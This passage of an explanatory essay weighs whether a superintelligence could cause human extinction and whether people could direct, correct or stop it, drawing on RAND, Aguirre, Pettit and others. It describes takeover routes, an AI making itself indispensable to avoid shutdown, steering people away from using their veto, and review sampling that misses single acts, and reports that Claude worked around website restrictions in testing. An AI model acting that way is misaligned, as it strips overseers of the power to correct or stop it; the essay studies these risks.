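In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but can never regain control of their future. They argue that extinction needs its own explanation, because people live in so many places and circumstances that even a global disaster could leave survivors who recover.

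Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a policy think tank, studied that problem with two colleagues. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he notes that killing 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. His team concluded that extinction would be very hard for an AI to bring about, though not impossible. The AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that posed the threat, persuade people to help it and conceal what it was doing, and keep going without human support, because it would still have to deal with the survivors after society had started to collapse.

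Vermeer's requirements are less reassuring if the AI takes power first. It could rule people for decades while they built the robots and fabs that would replace them, then decide what to do with the people. In that case, Leahy's "For a while" could prove right. The AI also wouldn't need to aim for human extinction. Kulveit and colleagues describe how AIs might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many could no longer afford to live.

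A system therefore wouldn't need to make chips without human workers to take over, because people could go on making them for whoever was in charge. Being able to do so wouldn't be enough for a takeover either. TSMC can make the world's most advanced chips, but this doesn't enable it to rule Taiwan, and fully automating the company wouldn't give it more weapons.

Whether needing human workers would keep an AI from causing human extinction depends on whether the AI wants to survive afterward. An AI that didn't care about its own future would not need to make chips, although it might stop working before it had killed everyone. One that meant to outlast humanity would eventually need a way to replace its processors, either by making simple chips or by moving to something like Cotra's biological machines. It could attack before it had that ability if it had enough equipment to last until it learned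 how.

The ability to make chips would not be enough for an AI to cause human extinction either. A self-sufficient AI might lack the power to kill everyone, or have no reason to. Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing to an AI that could get everything it wanted without taking what they had, but doubts that an AI would leave them alone if it could always use more resources to pursue its goals.

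## Whether such a system could be under human control

Whether people could control a system more capable than all of them combined depends partly on what control means. In Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, a king orders the sun to set, but only in the evening. He always gets his sunset, but he doesn't control the sun, because it would set at the same time if he ordered it to stay up. An AI system could likewise do everything people asked without being under their control.

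### Directing, correcting and stopping

People can direct a system if their instructions change what it does, correct it if they can notice unwanted behaviour and change it, and stop it if they can end what it is doing, even against resistance. They can have one of these powers without the others. A taxi passenger can direct the driver to an address but can't correct the steering, and a power company can stop a factory by cutting off its electricity but can't tell it what to make. People might also get what they asked for without having any of these powers, if the system was going to do it anyway.

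*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) distinguishes controlling a system from understanding it and instructing it. Control here means keeping or regaining command of a situation, especially when people can't understand or instruct the system in the normal way. The clearest example is unplugging the system, which overrides every other instruction. Even if a system has always followed instructions, its record may therefore not show whether people can control it.

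*Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025) sets a higher standard for meaningful human control, requiring that people can understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. No employer has all of these powers over an employee, because an employer can't rewrite an employee's goals. People could therefore have a good deal of control over a system without meeting Aguirre's standard.

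*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) questions whether control has to be control *of* something. A teacher or a political party can be "in control" by setting goals and achieving them, and people can lose some of this kind of control to AI far below superintelligence. Someone who can no longer get home without a navigation app has lost a little of it, even though they can turn the app off. The chip argument concerns a narrower kind of control, the power to direct, correct or stop the system itself.

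### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have long demanded "meaningful human control" over the use of force, without agreeing on what it means. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control. They start from the point that having a human "in the loop" isn't enough, because someone who only presses a button when a light goes on takes part in the decision but may know too little to influence it sensibly.

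Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it. If those facts or reasons had been different, its behaviour would have been different too. They illustrate a failure of this condition with an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly but was actually detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The king's sunset fails the same kind of test, because it would have happened in the same way if his reasons had been different.

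The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it might have, and also understand that others may hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. No one person meets both requirements, so the weapon isn't under meaningful human control.

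A superintelligent chipmaker might pass the tracking test more easily than a human company does. If residents had good reason to object to a chemical plant, the system might notice sooner and move the plant. It would have more trouble with tracing, because its advantage would come partly from plans whose effects no person could foresee. But tracing doesn't require anyone to follow every calculation. Pilots, for example, rely on engineers and inspectors for most of what they know about an aircraft. It is unclear whether designers could understand a superintelligence well enough in this looser sense.

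Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also think people can control a system without standing by to intervene. A commander might control a weapon by understanding it properly before launch and using it only where it will behave as intended. If this is right, people could control a superintelligence through its design, but they would need to understand it before they switched it on. Even under human control, the system might do terrible things, because it could track the reasons of someone with terrible aims.

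### A kind master

Pettit defines political freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in a person's life. A slave with a kind master may live as he likes for years, but he is still dominated, because the master could change his mind at any time. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies this idea to a hypothetical superintelligence that governs a limited area of policy. Even a perfectly benevolent system would dominate people unless they had an effective way to challenge its decisions.

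Rost argues more broadly that political institutions rest on the assumption that rulers and ruled are roughly comparable in intellect. A central bank can be secretive about its reasoning and still be answerable to a legislature, which can hire its own economists and appoint a new governor. Each check can make up for a weakness in another. If people understand far less than the system they supervise, all the checks may fail together, much as copies of one model can miss the same mistakes.

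Rost calls a difference in ability "radical" once it is large enough to undermine supervision, so supervision fails partly by definition. Rost doesn't show how large the difference would have to be. Rost also considers only a single system, and accepts that several superintelligences with different goals might check one another.

By Pettit's standard, a system that obeys people but could refuse could still dominate them. In ordinary speech, though, something can be under control even if it could refuse. People say that an elected government controls its army, even though most armies could overthrow their governments. This seems reasonable because the government doesn't rely only on a general's good intentions. A general who refuses an order risks arrest, and other officers may not follow. But if a system could defeat everyone who might enforce an order, only its own aims would keep it obedient.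 People could direct it, but they couldn't correct or stop it against its will.

Even an obedient system can weaken people's power to stop it. *Human Control* (2023) considers an agent that always shuts down when told to, with a vigilant human who gives the order whenever shutdown is needed. The agent can still avoid being shut down by making itself indispensable. If it is doing 10 units of harm but turning it off would cause a blackout that does 100, a sensible person will leave it on. People can thus come to depend on an AI, just as an AI might depend on human workers and so have a reason to keep them alive.

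*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to make people less likely to use their veto. If a system expects to succeed unless people override it, and it estimates a 10% chance of an override, lowering that chance to 1% raises its chance of success from 90% to 99%. It could do this without hurting anyone, for example by persuading people that an override is never worth the trouble. Even a correctly specified goal of human welfare, which would rule out killing everyone, could leave people with a formal veto that they could never use.

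This reasoning doesn't apply to a system that treats an override as a sign that it made a mistake. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 60% chance of doing people 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 20 units of harm. Going ahead is worth −2 on average. If people can recognise and veto a harmful plan, letting them decide is worth 6, so the system should want them to keep their veto. Now suppose the system is 99% sure that the plan is good, and people still catch every harmful plan but wrongly veto 5% of good ones. Going ahead is worth 9.7, and letting them decide is worth about 9.4. The better the system's judgement is relative to people's, the less reason it has to let them overrule it.

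### The argument in steps

The case that people couldn't control a superintelligence can be set out in seven steps:

1. People control a system only if they can notice when it departs from what they want, and can then correct or stop it even if it resists.
2. A superintelligence is better than all of humanity combined at every relevant task.
3. Those tasks include prediction, planning and persuasion.
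4. So a superintelligence that wanted to resist could hide what it was doing or prevent people from correcting it.
5. So people could rely on its cooperation only as long as its own aims favoured cooperating.
6. People have no reliable way to give a system the aims they want, or to check that it still has them.
7. So people would not control a superintelligence.

Step 1 sets a fairly high standard, which a system that obeys but could refuse doesn't meet. Anyone who thinks good design can be a form of control will reject step 1 but still has to address step 6. Aguirre accepts that training can teach an AI what people value, but says nobody knows, even in theory, how to make it care. He compares such an AI to a psychopath who knows what other people consider right and can act accordingly when it is useful.

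Step 4 follows less directly from steps 2 and 3 than it seems to. The humanity-level definition compares the system with people at the same task, but in a struggle for control the two sides perform opposing tasks, such as hiding and finding. Suppose a single scale measured both, and people scored 3 at hiding and 8 at finding. A system that scored 6 at hiding and 9 at finding would be better than people at both, but people would still find what it hid. Similarly, in mathematics, a simple program can check a proof that no person could have discovered. Persuasion is less likely to work this way, because no program can check whether a politician has changed her mind for good reasons.

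Whether people could control such a system also depends on what each side starts with. The best chess program will lose to a competent player if it starts with only a king and a pawn against a full set of pieces. People would start with the power stations, data centres and armies, and the system would have to get past all of these before anyone used them against it. Superior planning would help the system, but it doesn't follow from the definition alone that it would be enough.

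*On Controllability of AI* (2020) makes a slightly different claim, that less intelligent agents can't *permanently* control more intelligent ones. Permanent control is hard to achieve because even a small yearly risk can add up. If people had a 1% chance of losing control each year, they would have about a 90% chance of keeping it for ten years but only a 37% chance of keeping it for a century. But if the risk started at 1% and halved every year, the total risk would never exceed 2%. Whether the claim is true therefore depends on whether people's methods of control would improve faster than the system's ability to defeat them. Under the humanity-level definition, the system would also be better than people at inventing such methods, so people would need its help to keep up.

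### A week is two years

Aguirre argues that people would lose control even of a superintelligence inclined to obey them, because it would think much faster than they do. In *Keep the Future Human*, he imagines a chief executive whose employees all work 100 times as fast. While the executive spends a week considering a decision, the company does almost two years of work. *Control Inversion* uses a factor of 50, so the executive's eight-hour sleep lasts 400 hours for the company, or ten working weeks.

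In Clark's (2025) account in *Import AI 435*, the employees mean well but can't wait for the boss to wake up each time something needs approval, so they work around the boss and gradually take over the decisions. Clark, who works at Anthropic, found this analogy quite persuasive. It describes a loss of control without a rebellion, and many people have worked in organisations where something similar happened at normal human speed.

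Reviewing the system's work would quickly become impractical. Suppose one copy of the system, working at human speed, makes 48 important decisions in an eight-hour day, and each takes a person ten minutes to check. One full-time reviewer could keep up. At 100 times the speed, the copy would need 100 reviewers, and a thousand such copies would need 100,000, more than TSMC employs.

About 1,000 reviewers could instead check a random 1% of decisions. If the system did something unacceptable in 300 decisions, they would have a 95% chance of checking at least one of them. If it did so only once, they would have a 1% chance. Sampling can therefore reveal repeated problems, but it is unlikely to prevent a single disastrous act unless people know in advance which decisions are dangerous enough to check every time.

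The speed argument is weaker for physical work. Amodei expects models to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed but notes that the physical world may hold them back. If a wafer takes six months to go through a fab, people have six months to inspect what the system is making, although a system thinking 100 times as fast as they do has the equivalent of 50 years to think in that time. Owners can also slow a system down by giving it fewer processors or making it pause until someone approves the next step.

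Closing every night would be a disadvantage if competitors stayed open, and *Control Inversion* counts this pressure as a separate obstacle. Aguirre describes a chief executive or military commander who relies on an AI adviser that keeps being right. Following its advice makes sense each time, and ignoring it would give rivals an advantage, so eventually the human just clicks "yes, go ahead". People could still technically override the adviser, but they would have no good basis for deciding when to do so.

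### The fern and the power switch

Aguirre worries about more than the difference in speed. He compares a person controlling a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. The company's bylaws might require it to do what the fern wants, but the fern couldn't follow the company's business, let alone direct it. In another version, Aguirre asks readers to imagine being a newborn AGI, completely loyal to a creator that turns out to be a potted fern. The fern has left some notes and can answer one question a week, so the AGI has to make most decisions itself, despite its loyalty.

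He connects this to Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems. If a system can behave in *D* different ways, and the controller has *R* possible responses, then

$$\text{number of different outcomes} \geq \frac{D}{R}$$

If a system has a million kinds of behaviour and its controller has only a thousand responses, the controller can't reduce the outcomes to fewer than a thousand, even if only one of them is acceptable. Aguirre concludes that controlling a superintelligence would take about as many "knobs and dials" as the system has ways to behave.

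Ashby's law assumes that when the controller gives the same response to two different kinds of behaviour, the outcomes differ. This isn't true of a power switch. Turning a machine off has the same result whatever it was doing, so a switch with two positions can stop a system with a million kinds of behaviour. The law is therefore a good reason to think that people couldn't direct a superintelligence in detail, but a poor reason to think that they couldn't stop it. Their ability to stop it depends on whether the system could interfere with the switch or the people in charge of it.

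### Firms, access and divided services

People often control organisations that outmatch them. Shareholders who couldn't make a chip can dismiss the managers of TSMC, and a prime minister with no military training can command an army. But they rely on other people to do this. Courts enforce the shareholders' votes, other managers are available to replace the current ones, and employees can report what their bosses are doing. Rost makes a similar point about Cincinnatus, whom the Romans appointed dictator in 458 BC to deal with a military crisis. He resigned after sixteen days, although he could have held the office for six months. He lived among people who expected him to give up power and could have punished him for keeping it.

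The examples show that people can control something more capable than themselves if others of similar ability are willing to help. For a system more capable than all of humanity combined, the only helpers of similar ability would be other AIs. Some AI companies plan to use each generation of AI to align the next. Aguirre replies that the fern could charm a first-grader into looking after it. The first-grader could write instructions for a second-grader, and so on through every school year up to a college graduate, a manager, an executive and finally the head of General Motors. If each of these 16 handovers had a 95% chance of preserving the fern's wishes, the chance of all 16 preserving them would be only 44%. The calculation assumes that nobody along the way notices and repairs a mistake, whereas the companies hope their AIs will do so.

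Another objection is that intelligence isn't the same as power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that power also depends on access and resources, which people can withhold. A brilliant system with no network connection, money or robots can't do much. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) lists several of Bostrom's proposals along these lines, including "boxing", which confines a system physically or limits the information it can exchange, and "stunting", which runs it on inferior hardware. Such methods could work well, but only by making the system less capable in practice. A system that made chips on its own would need access to mines, power stations and fabs, so people who wanted it to do that job would have to give up much of this protection.

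Eric Drexler suggested in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get very advanced capabilities from many bounded AI services instead of one general agent. One service might design circuits, another schedule a fab and a third inspect wafers, and none would have the broad goals or range of skills to take over. Together they might do everything a superintelligent chipmaker could do. Aguirre recommends a similar approach, which he calls Tool AI. He thinks people can build very capable and controllable systems if no single system is highly autonomous, highly general and superhumanly intelligent all at once.

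The proposal to build a collection of AI services instead of a superintelligence is a good reply to the claim that people must choose between uncontrollable AI and no advanced AI. It doesn't show that people could control a superintelligence. Somebody also has to coordinate the services. If people do it, they will be slow, and companies will be tempted to hand the job to another AI. If that AI can give orders to all the others, the collection may start to act as a single system.

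The argument may also rely too heavily on its definition of superintelligence. If "all relevant tasks" covers only jobs such as designing chips and running mines, a system could be better than humanity at all of them and still be bad at defeating people who wanted to switch it off. If the tasks include winning any contest against humanity, step 4 is true by definition, but a system would have to do far more to count as superintelligent. An AI that people could reliably stop would not qualify, even if it made every chip in the world. People deciding whether to build a particular system would still need to know whether they could stop it, which they could not learn from a definition.

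### What no program can decide

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no computer program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, published in a journal in 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues used this result to argue that nobody could guarantee the containment of a superintelligence.

It works by contradiction. Suppose someone had a perfect checker, which could examine any program and its input and correctly determine whether running the program would harm people. Take any harmless calculation, *T*, and write a new program with two instructions:

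1. Run *T*.
2. If *T* finishes, do something that harms people.

The new program harms people if *T* eventually stops, and otherwise it never gets to its second instruction. The perfect checker could therefore be used to determine whether any program *T* stops. Turing proved that no program can do this for every *T*, so the perfect checker can't exist.

Fox (2024) partly disagrees in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. Rice's theorem, which generalises Turing's result, covers a wide range of questions about what programs compute. Fox finds that the theorem can't in general settle whether a checker could exist for traits of intelligent machines, such as being contained or moral, so it may be possible to check every machine for such a trait.

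Even if Alfonseca and colleagues are right, their conclusion is about a checker that works for every program. It doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. We can tell that a program that adds two numbers and displays the answer will stop, even though Turing proved that no method can tell this for every program. Developers could refuse to run any system that came without a safety proof. They would reject some safe systems, but they wouldn't need a checker that works for every program.

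The result also depends on unlimited time. If the power goes off after an hour, a program can carry out only a finite number of steps, and a checker could in principle go through them all. The result is not specific to superintelligence, since no perfect checker could exist for word processors either, and people use those safely.

The practical difficulties are much greater than the theoretical one. A proof would need an exact definition of harm, and it would have to cover both the system, which is an enormous collection of learned numbers, and the world it acts in. *Control Inversion* accepts that developers might achieve controlled superintelligence by formally verifying their systems and expanding their abilities gradually, but says this would mean reversing almost everything about how companies now build AI. AI could help by writing proofs, which a program such as Lean could check even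 if nobody trusted the AI, but Lean can't check whether the statement being proved is the right one.

### What current systems show

Evidence from current AI bears mostly on steps 1 and 6. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They have also become better at controlling, when asked, what their written reasoning reveals. The institute doesn't think other methods can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning, so people may be losing one of their best ways to notice a departure.

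Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company considered the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, nearly two months passed before anyone noticed what the model had done.

These findings show that developers can't yet make AI systems respect limits reliably, but they are weaker evidence about superintelligence. Anthropic eventually found out what Claude had done and was able to take away the model's access, which is how control is supposed to work. The chip argument is about a system that could prevent both. Current failures might get worse as models improve, or developers might learn from them while the models are still weak enough to correct. The evidence makes it hard to believe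 that control will come automatically with greater capability, but it can't show that control is impossible.

CBS News reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads the AI Futures Project, told his followers in September that companies can't control today's AIs and that future ones will be harder to understand. Tegmark told CBS that if companies raced without restraint to build billions of superintelligent robots, he would put the chance of losing control in the next few decades well above 50%. Both are expert judgements about where current trends lead, not measured results.

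### What governments and campaigners mean

Politicians use "human control" much more loosely than philosophers do. After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, China said in its account of the talks that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Trump mentioned joint guardrails but gave no details. According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

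Being involved in a decision is a much weaker requirement than controlling it. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by an AI is involved, but might meet neither of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions. The promise could still be useful because it would rule out weapons that nobody supervises. But it has little bearing on a system that was better than the officer, and the officer's whole government, at deciding what the officer would see.

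"Human control" also doesn't specify which humans would have it. Kokotajlo warned that if companies controlled superintelligence, power would be extremely concentrated because the systems would obey a tiny handful of people. Leahy doubts that whoever built a superintelligence could simply tell it what to do and rule the world. He told The Great Simplification that having such control would be the optimistic scenario, although he wouldn't trust any person or group with so much power. By Pettit's standard, everyone else would then be at the mercy of the system's owners, even though humans controlled it.

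Campaigners for a ban generally use "control" to mean the power to stop a system or change what it does against its will. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), by the founder and head of ControlAI, argues that international security rests on the assumption that humans control the most dangerous weapons. It says superintelligent systems would be agents with their own objectives instead of tools, fully autonomous and able to overpower national security institutions. A system that fits this description is uncontrollable almost by definition, so the case for a ban depends on whether companies are about to build one.

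In a reply in Persuasion, the magazine that published Miotti's article, the writer argues that no one can measure intelligence and compare it between people and machines, that self-improvement will level off as almost every other process does, and that AI won't spontaneously develop its own goals. The writer favours government standards and testing, and worries that a ban would block tools that could protect people from pandemics and asteroids.

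The point about measurement is fair, but a system could win a conflict even if its intelligence can't be measured. Leahy also expects self-improvement to level off eventually, but far above the human level. The argument about control doesn't require spontaneous goals either, because *The Veto Variable* describes how a goal that people chose could give a system a reason to weaken their veto. The author also says that people can now follow a chatbot's deliberations by clicking on its "thinking" indicator, but the UK institute's findings make this much less reassuring.

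Miotti's proposal relies on chips being hard to make. The most advanced AI chips depend on a few companies, such as TSMC and ASML, and large data centres are visible from space. Governments could therefore find out who was assembling enough computing power to build a superintelligence, and use sanctions or export controls to stop them. People could then control whether such a system was built, even if they couldn't control it afterwards. Miotti expects this opportunity to disappear, perhaps within a few years, because better chips and algorithms might let developers use too little hardware for anyone to notice.
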